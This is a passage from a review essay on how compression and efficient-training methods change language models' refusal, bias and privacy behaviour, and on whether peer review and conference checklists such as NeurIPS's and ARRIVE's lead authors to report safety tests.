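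Lost ability may also be inflating some of these safety scores. Von Rad and colleagues pruned weights both freely and in a stricter pattern that removes exactly two of every four neighboring weights, which some hardware can speed up. For Qwen pruned with Wanda, the stricter pattern lowered retained knowledge from 90.4 to 82.8 percent but raised retained safety from 76.7 to 89.3 percent. The same thing happened with SparseGPT. Without a count of failed attempts, nobody can tell whether the more damaged models refused more often.

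Removing whole layers has a clearer effect. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) tested this on small models from four families, and refusal rates for unsafe prompts fell in all of them, from 66–97 percent to 29–51 percent. Researchers usually "heal" a pruned model with a short round of retraining, and the choice of data affects which behaviors return. The original Qwen model refused 97 percent of unsafe prompts but also 51 percent of benign ones. Healing on a mix that included safety examples restored both kinds of refusal. The paper's own recipe, which used no safety examples for Qwen, produced a model that refused 6 percent of benign prompts and 50 percent of unsafe ones. Reporting only the benign refusals would make this look like a great success and hide the drop in refusals of unsafe prompts.

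Pruning can also improve refusal if the engineer chooses which weights to remove for that purpose. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removed weights associated with unsafe output and raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 55.7 to 93.2 percent. Readers can therefore infer little from the word "pruning" in a paper's title about whether refusal will rise or fall.

Low-rank factorization replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thin ones. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million numbers, while two tables of 4,096 by 1,024 have 8.4 million in total. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) applied three versions of the method to a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. The compressed models gave away more personal details from earlier in a conversation, both when asked directly and after examples that showed the model declining to share them.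 They were also worse at judging whether an action was wrong, and two of the three methods made income predictions less fair across groups.

On the other hand, the compressed models reproduced fewer email addresses from their training data and were mostly more robust to altered inputs. Both gains could come from lost ability. A model can't leak an address it has forgotten, and Asante and colleagues measure robustness as the drop in accuracy from clean to altered inputs, which can shrink when the model gets worse on the clean ones. If clean accuracy fell from 90 to 70 percent and altered accuracy from 50 to 45, the drop would shrink from 40 points to 25 even though the model got worse on both. Their main results also come from a raw language model, so they can't show how compression affects trained refusals.

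### Removing or merging experts

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *SLEM* (2026) explains that this routing saves computation but not memory, because the computer still has to store every expert. Expert pruning deletes whole experts, usually after a calibration run, and expert merging combines several into one.

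*Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* tested both approaches on a Qwen model and an ERNIE model while varying the proportion of safety data. Expert compression was highly sensitive to that proportion. The merging method HC-SMoE gave the least stable results. Quantization was generally more stable, though it still had some effect. Some heavily pruned models looked less erratic on selected fairness benchmarks even though their written answers differed more from the original model's.

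The way HC-SMoE groups experts may be part of the reason. *REAP the Experts* (2025) found that it tends to leave important experts unmerged and pack the rest into a few clusters, some containing tens of experts. The paper measured accuracy, not safety, but its results showed a similar dependence on data. When the calibration text came from general web pages instead of code, several compressed models scored zero at programming. Refusal is probably vulnerable to the same problem.

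A server can also keep all the experts but use fewer of them for each token. *SafeStart* (2026) proposes a remedy for the resulting loss of safety. A rule limited to changes in a model's stored weights would not cover this method or cache compression.

### Cheaper training

Papers on efficient training are harder to compare because there is no finished original model to serve as the baseline. In *No Free Efficiency*, Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) dealt with this for image classifiers by adjusting the amount of training data until the efficiently trained and conventionally trained models were equally accurate. One efficient method trained on a small set of especially informative pictures, and another started from an existing model instead of from scratch. Both methods produced models that were easier to fool with tiny changes to a picture, and attackers could more easily work out which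 pictures had been used in training.

For language models, Liu and colleagues studied simplified reinforcement learning, which skips the usual first stage of training on example answers. They compared two mathematics models trained this way with a conventionally trained one. AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, succeeded on 91.9 percent of AdvBench prompts against the conventional model and on 99 to 100 percent against the other two. It also needed fewer steps against those two, about 0.5 on average compared with 4.3 for the conventional model. But the conventional model was also easy to jailbreak, and the three models' training differed in other ways, so Liu and colleagues can't attribute the difference to the missing stage. Anyone writing a reporting rule for training papers would first have to decide what the more efficient model should be compared with.

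### Which savings have safety evidence

Several efficiency methods appear to have no published safety test. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* lists papers that project the cache into fewer dimensions, or use a small helper model to make up for a compressed cache, and notes that none of them checked whether models still refused harmful requests. *SLEM*, which merges experts without calibration data, reports its gains in general knowledge, mathematics and code. Training on selected data has been tested in image classifiers, but its effect on a chat model's refusals is still an open question.

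| Method | What changes | Strongest evidence | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache quantization | rounded keys and values | *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, 11 models | small at 8 bits in most models, severe loss at 2 bits, model-dependent between |
| Dropping cache entries | fewer stored tokens | Yang, Cao and colleagues, 3 models | fewer harmful replies, largely through failed attempts |
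| Shorter reasoning | weights or instructions | Zeng and colleagues, 6 base models | often worse, by up to 10.8 points; better with some recipes |
| Removing scattered weights | half the weights set to zero | von Rad and colleagues, 2 models | no loss in one model, clear loss in the other |
| Removing layers | fewer layers | *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, 4 families | worse in every family before retraining |
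| Removing "unsafe" weights | weights chosen for their link to unsafe output | *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* | better |
| Distillation | a new, smaller model | von Rad and colleagues, 3 students | worse on safety, mixed on fairness |
| Low-rank factorization | large weight tables split into thin ones | Asante and colleagues, mainly 1 raw model | worse on personal data and ethics, apparently better on robustness |
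| Pruning or merging experts | fewer experts | *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression*, 2 models | unstable, no consistent direction |
| Simplified reinforcement learning | the training recipe | Liu and colleagues, 3 mathematics models | easier to jailbreak, cause uncertain |

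## Studies of what authors and reviewers value

There are at least five plausible explanations for why researchers rarely test their new efficiency methods for safety, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see if it were right |
|---|---|
| Authors assume that a model which keeps its quality keeps its safety | Authors who know the contrary evidence add safety tests |
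| Reviewers don't ask | Few reviews of compression papers mention refusal or bias, and authors supply the tests when a review does |
| Safety tests cost time and need judges | Method papers include cheap multiple-choice tests such as BBQ and leave out refusal tests |
| Authors inherit their comparisons from earlier papers | New papers use whatever tests the rival methods used |
| Authors test raw language models, which have no trained refusal to lose | Refusal tests appear once the models are chat models, and bias tests appear either way |

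Several of these explanations could be true at once. None of the studies below asked authors why they left out safety metrics, so most of the evidence is indirect. It concerns what researchers praise in their own papers and what reviewers complain about.

### What highly cited papers praise

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) is the closest reading of researchers' priorities. It covers the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every property that a sentence presented as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work, read ten papers together to find other values, and then went through the whole set.

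| Value or topic | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Any mention of possible harm | 2% |

Of the two papers that mentioned harm, only one discussed it. None of the 100 papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Pairs of readers agreed on 87 percent of their sentence labels, but their agreement on which values appeared in a paper as a whole was only moderate (0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This is a reason not to make much of the difference between 89 and 84 percent, but it hardly affects the much larger difference between 84 and 2 percent.

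Birhane and colleagues point out that authors write papers to persuade reviewers, so the sentences they studied show what authors believe reviewers want. This is consistent with the idea that nobody asks for safety tests, but is far from showing it. The most cited papers aren't typical, and the newest date from 2019, before NeurIPS asked for impact statements and before chat models had refusal behavior that efficiency methods could weaken. The team also skipped the results sections, so it would have missed a table of errors by group if the paper didn't mention those errors elsewhere.

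Two of their observations apply more directly to compression. First, papers treated performance as average correctness, weighting every test item equally, and didn't discuss alternatives. In the blond-hair experiment, such an average barely changed while errors shifted between groups. Second, papers used words like "progress" and "improvement" as if they meant accuracy. Compression papers use "near-lossless" in much the same way. It sounds like a description of the whole model but usually refers to perplexity and a few quizzes.

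In papers that valued efficiency, it mostly meant the ability to scale up. Only 15 percent of them valued needing few resources, and none gave evidence that efficiency helped people with little computing power. Still, the field tends to treat efficiency as good in itself. The NeurIPS checklist, which *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces, lists better efficiency among the possible ways to mitigate harm. Authors who see compression this way have little prompting to ask whether it does damage, although this is a guess.

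### Novelty and efficiency in 226,600 abstracts

Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended this approach to 226,600 abstracts from 86 publication venues between 2013 and 2022. They settled on ten values, labelled 1,032 sentences by hand and built word lists to recognize each value automatically. On held-back sentences, the lists reached F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.88. (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of finds that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

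Novelty and efficiency tended to occur together. The measure behind this finding, pointwise mutual information, compares how often two values share an abstract with how often they would by chance:

PMI = log( P(both) / (P(novelty) × P(efficiency)) )

If half of all abstracts stressed novelty and 30 percent stressed efficiency, we would expect 15 percent to stress both by chance. If 20 percent actually did, the ratio of actual to expected would be 1.33 and the PMI would be positive.

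This suggests that researchers often present efficiency work as a new method, as most compression papers seem to do. Abstracts can't show what researchers tested, since a paper with AdvBench results in an appendix could easily have an abstract about speed alone. Jiang and colleagues warn against using their labels to draw conclusions about full papers. Their data also end in 2022, the year of the GPTQ paper. One of the ten values covers fairness, bias, privacy and ethics, so someone could use the same word lists to count how often efficiency abstracts mention it.

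The emphasis on new methods also affects incentives. *Position* (2024), which urges the field to publish negative results, criticizes the use of predictive performance as a proxy for a method's worth. Testing whether a new quantizer preserves refusal does little for a paper's chances of acceptance. If refusal is preserved, the author has a null result that will interest few readers, and if it declines, the method looks worse than rivals whose authors never checked. The exception is when the author expects an improvement, as the team behind *Sparse Model Soups* had some reason to. This is also an inference, but it would explain why even authors who know about the problem leave the test out.

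### What reviewers complain about

ICLR, a third large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) collected more than 74,000 reviews from 2024 and 2025. For a sample of 4,000 papers, they had the language model GPT-4o sort each complaint in the reviews into categories such as novelty, experiments or writing. In a check on a small set, its labels matched the researchers' 84 percent of the time.

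Reviewers often complain about experiments, and reviews of low-rated papers averaged more than one such complaint. The usual complaints were weak baselines (the rival methods in a comparison), too few datasets and missing ablations (tests that remove part of a method to see what it contributes). In a statistical model that predicted a review's rating, complaints about novelty had the most weight (0.47), followed by complaints about experiments (0.32).

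Another category covers ethics and broader impact, including complaints that a paper ignores bias, fairness or safety. It isn't among the eleven strongest predictors of the rating. The model can't show that reviewers don't care about these issues, because it puts all features on a common scale, so a rare complaint gets a small weight even if it greatly lowers the rating of every paper where it appears. GPT-4o might also classify a request for a refusal test as "too few datasets". The model also didn't predict ratings very well, with an F1 score of 0.49 compared with 0.43 for one that used only the length of the reviewer's comments.

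Kargaran and colleagues chose their sample by the papers' outcomes, not by topic, so it doesn't show what reviewers of compression papers ask for. A simple, direct check would be to search the public reviews of compression papers for requests to test refusal, bias or truthfulness, and then see what the authors did in response.

If reviewers requested safety tests, authors would probably run them more often than not. Reviewers tended to raise their ratings when authors replied with evidence, including new experiments. In 2025, ICLR accepted 55.7 percent of the papers whose average rating rose during the discussion and 7.8 percent of those whose rating stayed the same. Better papers presumably get both the higher ratings and the acceptances, so the discussion doesn't account for the whole difference. But authors still have a strong reason to run a test that a reviewer requests. The claim that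 reviewers don't request safety tests is plausible but will remain unproven until someone searches the reviews for such requests.

Reviewers' expectations may also vary by field. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, studied 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 and found that papers with the same average score had different odds of acceptance depending on their topic. For scores near 5 in 2026, the chance of acceptance differed by more than 6 percentage points in half of all pairs of topics. The data can't establish why, and some of the differences may be justified. Xu, Dai and colleagues recommend that each research area write down what its reviewers treat as essential. Compression researchers could then add a safety test to their list without waiting for a whole conference to change its rules.

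### The price of one more experiment

Many authors already feel that reviewers demand too much. In August and September 2025, Rao, Payan and colleagues surveyed 2,385 ICLR participants, most of them both authors and reviewers, for *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025). About 33 percent agreed that open review, where reviews are public, compels them to do "additional, unnecessary analyses or experiments" during the discussion, and about 29 percent disagreed.

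The survey question compared open with closed review and didn't mention safety. In written comments, 36 people said that ICLR's discussion phase caused extra stress or work, and they generally blamed its unlimited rounds of replies rather than its openness. So the survey is decent evidence that experiments requested late in the process annoy a sizable minority, but much weaker evidence about how authors would react to a test they knew about before submitting.

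The running time, at least, is small. Suppose an author sends the 520 AdvBench requests to a 4-bit build that writes 110 tokens per second, the speed of the imaginary builds in the opening table, and stops each reply after 128 tokens, as Kaya did:

520 × 128 / 110 ≈ 605 seconds

That is about ten minutes per build, even when prompts are processed one at a time. Longer replies would take proportionally longer, and a paper with seven models at three bit widths would need 21 runs plus the baselines.

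Labelling takes more work. A program can mark a multiple-choice answer, but a refusal test needs a judge that can tell a refusal from a harmful reply. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes the usual options as evaluators released with a benchmark and general safety classifiers such as Llama Guard. It compares two evaluators to make its results more robust. Automated labelling is fairly cheap. Kargaran and colleagues spent $500 on GPT-4o to label roughly 16,000 reviews of 4,000 papers, or about 3 cents per review. At that rate, labelling 520 short replies would cost about $16. Checking the judge against human labels takes more effort, and the refusal experiments showed how much that check can matter.

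Cost explains some reluctance to test refusal, but it can't be the main reason efficiency papers omit safety metrics in general. BBQ and TruthfulQA both have multiple-choice versions that need no judge, yet the partial evidence from audits suggests that method papers don't often report scores on them.

### Inherited tables and assumed safety

Inheritance has the most direct support of the five explanations. Birhane and colleagues found that papers reuse the same datasets for years or even decades without criticizing them, and that authors often choose a dataset to show an improvement over an earlier result. Research on quantizing language models fits this description closely, since recent papers still share GPTQ's calibration set-up and a couple of standard perplexity tests. A new author needs the rival method's score on the same test for comparison, and there is usually no such score for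 refusal.

Copying from earlier papers explains the older pruning literature much less well. The researchers whose papers Blalock and colleagues collected copied rather little from each other's experiments, yet nearly all of them measured quality only as accuracy. Copying can explain why the gap persists in a field with a standard results table, but something else must have led so many pruning researchers to measure only accuracy. The wider habit of equating performance with average correctness is a reasonable candidate.

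It is harder to tell whether authors assume that quality tracks safety, because these studies examined texts rather than beliefs. That assumption can't fully explain why safety goes unreported, because the teams led by Frantar and Wee both knew of the problem and still left safety out of a main results table. But those two teams were unusually well informed, and many other authors may never have considered the problem.

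Some well-known methods did use raw language models, but the claim that this is why authors left out safety metrics is also an inference about motive. If that is the reason, refusal tests should appear when authors move to chat models, but they didn't in *LLMCBench*.

### Would the missing scores add anything?

A more respectable reason to leave out safety scores is that they might largely duplicate the accuracy scores. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were strongly correlated with general capability. Their title refers to presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

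They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks into a single score, the weighted sum that varied most across the models, which captured 71 percent of the variation. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

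| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, enough information given | answering correctly despite a stereotype | 76.8% |
| AdvGLUE | coping with altered sentences | 65.5% |
| CrowS-Pairs | preferring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| GCG | resisting automated jailbreak suffixes | −28.4% |
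| Human jailbreaks | resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| BBQ, too little information given | answering "unknown" | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

If TruthfulQA mostly measures ability, then a compression paper that shows the model kept its ability already provides much of the same information. The same problem weakens the trustworthiness score in *LLMCBench*, which combines TruthfulQA with AdvGLUE. If the field adopted that score as its safety metric, researchers would learn little about safety from it.

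But in the same table, resistance to jailbreaks (a measure of refusal) and scores on the ambiguous BBQ questions (a measure of bias) do not rise with capability, and compressed models have regressed on both. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' propensity for dangerous behavior in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. Ren and colleagues tested harmful requests with jailbreaks attached, so their figures don't directly cover the plain requests that many compression studies use.

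Even a high correlation describes differences between models, while a compression paper compares one model before and after a change. For example, suppose three models have accuracies of 50, 60 and 70 percent and truthfulness scores of 40, 50 and 60, so the rankings match perfectly. Quantizing the third model could still lower its accuracy to only 69.5 while its truthfulness drops to 45. Larger training runs tend to raise both scores (TruthfulQA's correlation with training compute is 83.1 percent), but rounding a finished model's weights does not reverse that training, so the two scores need not fall together.

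Ren and colleagues recognize this distinction in their discussion of calibration. They don't mean calibration data but whether a model that reports 70 percent confidence is right 70 percent of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, splits into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement

The refinement part of the Brier score shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so across chat models the score follows accuracy almost exactly (a 95.5 percent correlation). It may still isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. Compression is slightly less clear-cut because it can also change accuracy. But when a compressed model is nearly lossless, a large change in a safety score is hard to attribute to lost ability. The clearest example is Rath and Maliakkal's pruned Mistral, whose perplexity barely rose while its share of stereotyped answers nearly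 doubled.

They can reply that norms such as holding the model constant have historically been weak and that follow-up work tends to drift away from them. Compression research is less prone to this than most fields, because it depends on comparing the compressed model with the original. But it still happens, as in the two vLLM documents without a baseline in Singh's audit.

The objection is still a reason to choose safety tests carefully. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in commercial model releases, but it correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. An author who reports it may therefore be adding another reasoning test. BBQ's bias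 score on ambiguous questions would be a better choice.

The formula can matter as much as the questions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. When models are scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the hit rates on safe and unsafe records, the ranking has a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. When they are scored only by how many harmless records they recognize, it is 0.16. R-Judge's official measure is F1, and a program that answers "unsafe" every time would do well on it. With 52.7 percent of the records unsafe, it finds every unsafe record and is right 52.7 percent of the time, so

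F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.690

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that.

Wang, Han and colleagues also ran into a problem that applies to much of the compression literature. With seven models, two safety benchmarks appeared to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Most experiments on refusal in compressed models cover fewer than a dozen models, so any finding they report on whether quality and safety move together across models is fragile.

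## Evidence on whether conference checklists change papers

If authors skip safety tests partly because nobody asks for them, conferences could start asking for these tests. Since 2019, conferences have asked for code, error bars and a discussion of possible harms, and researchers have tried to measure how authors responded. None of these rules required a safety test before and after compression, so the evidence applies to such a test only by analogy.

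### Code and error bars at NeurIPS 2019

In 2019 NeurIPS introduced three measures, which Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) describe in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*:

- a policy that expected, but did not require, code with accepted papers that tested a new algorithm
- a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce the results of accepted papers
- a mandatory checklist, which authors filled in at submission and again for the final version

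The checklist had questions about the description of the algorithm, the choice of settings, the definition of the measures and the error bars. Authors could answer yes, no or not applicable.

Fewer than half of final NeurIPS papers came with code in 2018, compared with 74.4 percent in 2019. But the organizers launched all three measures together and had no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell how much the checklist contributed. ICML 2019, which encouraged authors to submit code and told them it would count in the decision, reached 67 percent. Some of the rise at NeurIPS may therefore reflect a wider trend.

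The answers on the form were also not fully reliable. About 40 percent of authors said they had supplied code with the first submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5 percent of those papers. Some of the remaining 28.5 percent may also have included code, since a reviewer can overlook a link.

Reporting error bars is more like reporting safety results, because both can require extra experiments. While 87 percent of submissions claimed to define their measures clearly, 36 percent marked error bars as not applicable. Only 9 percent gave theory as their main subject, so probably many of the 36 percent contained experiments. An author who doesn't want to run a refusal test could likewise mark it "not applicable."

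When NeurIPS asked reviewers whether the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a submission, 34 percent said yes. Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were often more likely to be accepted, but Pineau and colleagues warn that the topic or the reviewers' expectations could explain this. They found no conclusive evidence that the program improved the quality of papers.

### Ten thousand checklists in language processing

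*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) is the largest study of checklist answers. It covers 10,405 submissions to four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021, excluding withdrawn papers and those rejected without review. The checklist had up to 19 items. Authors had to say whether their paper included each piece of information, but they didn't have to include it.

The researchers compared accepted papers from 2020 and 2021 with 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, which a team including Smith and Dodge had checked by hand for ten of the checklist items. Eight of the ten items were more common in the later papers.

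This is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because the earlier figures come from people reading papers and the later ones from authors describing their own. Suppose half of all papers included some item both before and after the checklist. If only 71.5 percent of "yes" answers were correct, as with the code answers at NeurIPS, the authors' answers would put the rate at 0.50 / 0.715, or 70 percent. Reporting would appear to have risen 20 points even though the papers hadn't changed. The small earlier sample adds uncertainty, since a rate of 50 percent measured on 50 papers has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Magnusson and colleagues describe only a possible increase.

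The answers hardly changed after the checklist's introduction. Excluding a few items whose wording or answer options changed, the largest difference between any two conferences was 6.6 percentage points on a single item and 2.2 points on average. The researchers take this as a sign that reporting stagnated, though the data cover only about a year.

Some authors evidently filled in the checklist without considering the questions. About 6 percent of submissions (664) had "yes" for every answer. Their acceptance rates were 3.3 to 9.9 percentage points below average across the four conferences, although acceptance otherwise rose with the number of "yes" answers. That rise doesn't show that reporting more helps a paper get accepted, because careful authors may both report more and write better papers.

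Reviewers at the two other conferences that surveyed them were more positive than those at NeurIPS. About 60 percent called the checklist somewhat useful, 17 percent very useful and 23 percent not useful. The results aren't directly comparable because the NeurIPS question had no "somewhat" option and included one for reviewers who hadn't read the answers. Neither result measures whether authors did anything differently.

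Three of the items concern efficiency (computing hardware, running time and number of parameters), but none concerns refusal, bias or truthfulness. An author could therefore answer "yes" to every item with a results table that includes the usual measures of speed and size but no measure of safety.

### The impact statement of 2020

NeurIPS tried a more open-ended approach to social harms in 2020. It required every submission to include a statement of the work's broader impact, good and bad, which didn't count toward the page limit. The rules were ambiguous about how the statement could affect acceptance. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports that the conference said it would reject no paper solely because of its statement, but also that it might reject papers on ethical grounds.

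About 9 percent of submissions left the statement out, and most of the others included one of around 100 words. The official guidance also supplied a sentence for theoretical papers, saying that the research had no foreseeable societal consequence, and some papers used it word for word.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements from the 1,899 accepted papers, in random order, and grouped the impacts described in them. A statement could fall into several groups.

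| Impact discussed | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 90 | 30.0% |
| Bias and fairness | 72 | 24.0% |
| Robustness and reliability | 64 | 21.3% |
| Privacy | 58 | 19.3% |
| Accuracy | 38 | 12.7% |
| Environment | 30 | 10.0% |

Efficiency was the impact authors mentioned most often, and they usually presented it as a benefit. Some said that less computation would save money or energy, or let more people use a method. Others treated efficiency as good in itself.

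The exceptions concern what people might do with cheaper AI. One team wrote that cheaper devices could worsen privacy breaches and surveillance, and another that greater efficiency might harm privacy in unexpected ways. In the examples that Nanayakkara and colleagues quote under efficiency, no author asks whether the more efficient model itself behaves worse than the original.

This omission was forgivable in 2020, because the first studies of bias in pruned networks appeared only that year. Still, the statements show that authors can fulfil a request to reflect on harm without running any tests. The 300 statements come from papers on all subjects, so they can't show what compression researchers wrote.

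NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explain that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The new checklist included a question about negative societal impacts, which authors could discuss anywhere in the paper. That discussion now counted toward the page limit, which rose from eight pages to nine, so it took up space that authors could have used for results. The announcement does not measure whether the 2020 statements had changed anyone's research.

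### What NeurIPS asks in 2026

The current NeurIPS checklist has 16 questions, and none asks for a safety comparison between an original model and a modified one. The table below lists the questions that come closest. The last column shows how each might apply to a hypothetical paper that compresses a chat model and tests only perplexity and accuracy, as inferred from the question's wording.

| Question | What authors must say | Possible honest answer without a safety test |
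|---|---|---|
| Claims | whether the abstract and introduction match the results | Yes, if "near-lossless" refers to the accuracy tests |
| Limitations | whether the paper discusses its limitations | Yes, after noting that it covers only two model families |
| Statistical significance | whether it gives error bars or similar information | Yes, for the accuracy results |
| Broader impacts | whether it discusses positive and negative effects on society | Yes, with a paragraph on cheaper access and misuse |
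| Safeguards | whether it describes protections for releasing high-risk models | Not applicable, if the authors release only code |

The limitations question could catch more than this. Its guidelines tell authors to consider how far their claims generalize if they used only a few datasets, and to discuss privacy and fairness where applicable. A conscientious author might therefore test for bias, or at least admit that the paper doesn't. But in its guidelines on broader impacts, NeurIPS tells authors that a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks needn't come with a warning that it could help people train deepfake generators faster. Researchers presenting a general compression method could reasonably think the same exemption covers them.

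The strongest wording is in the conference's code of ethics, which NeurIPS (2026) reprints in its main-track handbook. Under the code, researchers should consider "any suspected biases" in their models and inspect whether the models contain or exacerbate bias. This is close to a request for a before-and-after test, but it depends on the researcher suspecting bias, and one who assumes that compression preserves behavior has no reason to.

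Answering "no" to most checklist questions carries little risk. Under the handbook, a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and reviewers should reward authors for being open about limitations and possible harm. A few questions are treated more strictly. According to the guidelines, reviewers will not look kindly on a "no" about whether the claims match the results or, in a paper with experiments, whether readers could reproduce the results. NeurIPS can evidently signal that some omissions matter more than others, but it has not done so for societal impact.

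Reviewers have to say whether the authors adequately addressed limitations and negative societal impact, but if they think so, they can simply write "yes". They don't have to read supplementary material, so they might miss a safety table in an appendix.

### One completed checklist

He, Xue and colleagues (2026) include a completed checklist with their preprint, *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration*, which is about designing chips that run language models faster. A refusal test would make no sense for this paper because it doesn't compress a model, but the paper shows how efficiency researchers can use the form.

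| Question | Answer | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Yes | the paper says that all tests ran in simulation |
| Code and data | Not applicable | the authors are still finishing the code repository |
| Error bars | No | all the experiments show that the method works |
| Broader impacts | No | there is no such discussion |
| Safeguards | Not applicable | the authors release no high-risk model |

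The "no" on broader impacts is candid and within the rules. The checklist answer lists what a discussion could have covered, including wider deployment of AI systems that need a lot of computing power. The researchers had therefore thought of a possible harm by the time they filled in the form, but they mentioned it only there.

The answer about code is harder to defend. "Not applicable" should mean that a paper has no experiments requiring code, and this one has many. According to the abstract, the code is already available. The reason given for leaving out error bars doesn't address the question, since error bars would help readers judge whether the experiments support the paper's conclusions.

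One preprint on chip design can't establish how compression researchers answer the checklist. That would require counting answers across a defined set, such as every compression paper NeurIPS accepted in one year, and nobody appears to have published such a count. The data should be available, because NeurIPS publishes each paper's final checklist with the paper. Anyone making the count should compare the answers with the papers, since the chip-design preprint's checklist alone would have given the wrong impression of its code.

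### Public answers and automatic checks

Language-processing conferences now use a broader checklist than their 2020 form. According to ACL Rolling Review, the current Responsible NLP checklist draws largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and two earlier lists on data and reproducibility. It covers potential impacts as well as datasets, experiments and the amount of computing used.

Since EMNLP 2025, accepted papers have included their completed checklists as appendices. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) argues that authors may think harder about their answers when everyone can read them. Misleading answers can also lead to rejection without full review. Magnusson and colleagues had recommended publishing the checklists for similar reasons. Publication should at least make false answers easier to find, but it doesn't make a "yes"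 to a vague question more informative.

Software could help authors catch mistakes earlier. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 of a language-model assistant that compared papers with the checklist. Such a tool can only check papers against the questions on the list, which currently includes no question about refusal tests.

The NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets has the firmest rules. Authors who submit a dataset must attach a Croissant file, a description of the data in a standard format that software can read. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) added required fields on limitations, possible biases and intended use. Vanschoren and colleagues also gave authors an online editor for filling in the fields and a program for checking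 the file.

According to the track's reviewing guidelines, also from NeurIPS (2026), the organizers rejected submissions that clearly lacked a valid file after the deadline. Software then produced a report on whether each remaining dataset's links worked and its required fields were present. Reviewers still had to judge the content and flag empty or placeholder text, which could also lead to rejection.

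This shows that a large conference can enforce a structured reporting rule, although the rule applies to datasets and not to compressed models. Software can check that someone has filled in a field about bias, but not whether the entry is true or whether anyone looked for bias. The fields are also too new to have a record of results.

### A randomized trial in animal research

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from biology. The ARRIVE guidelines list what a report of an animal experiment should include, such as how researchers housed the animals and assigned them to groups. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether asking authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist improved their papers.

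A trial randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE in 2015 to two groups. Authors in one group received an email saying that they had to complete a reporting checklist, with the page number for each item, before their manuscript could go forward. The other group went through the journal's normal process, which already encouraged authors to follow the guidelines behind the checklist. Authors, editors and peer reviewers didn't know about the trial. Two trained assessors then scored each of the 672 accepted papers without knowing its group, and a third settled disagreements.

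No paper in either group met all the guidelines. The median paper met 36.8 percent of the relevant items without the request and 39.5 percent with it. Of the 38 items, only the description of how the animals were kept improved significantly.

| Information in the paper | Without the request | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| Living conditions, such as food, light and temperature | 52.1% | 74.1% |
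| Whether researchers assigned animals at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| How they chose the number of animals | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Which animals they excluded | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| Whether assessors knew which treatment an animal had received | 18.8% | 19.2% |

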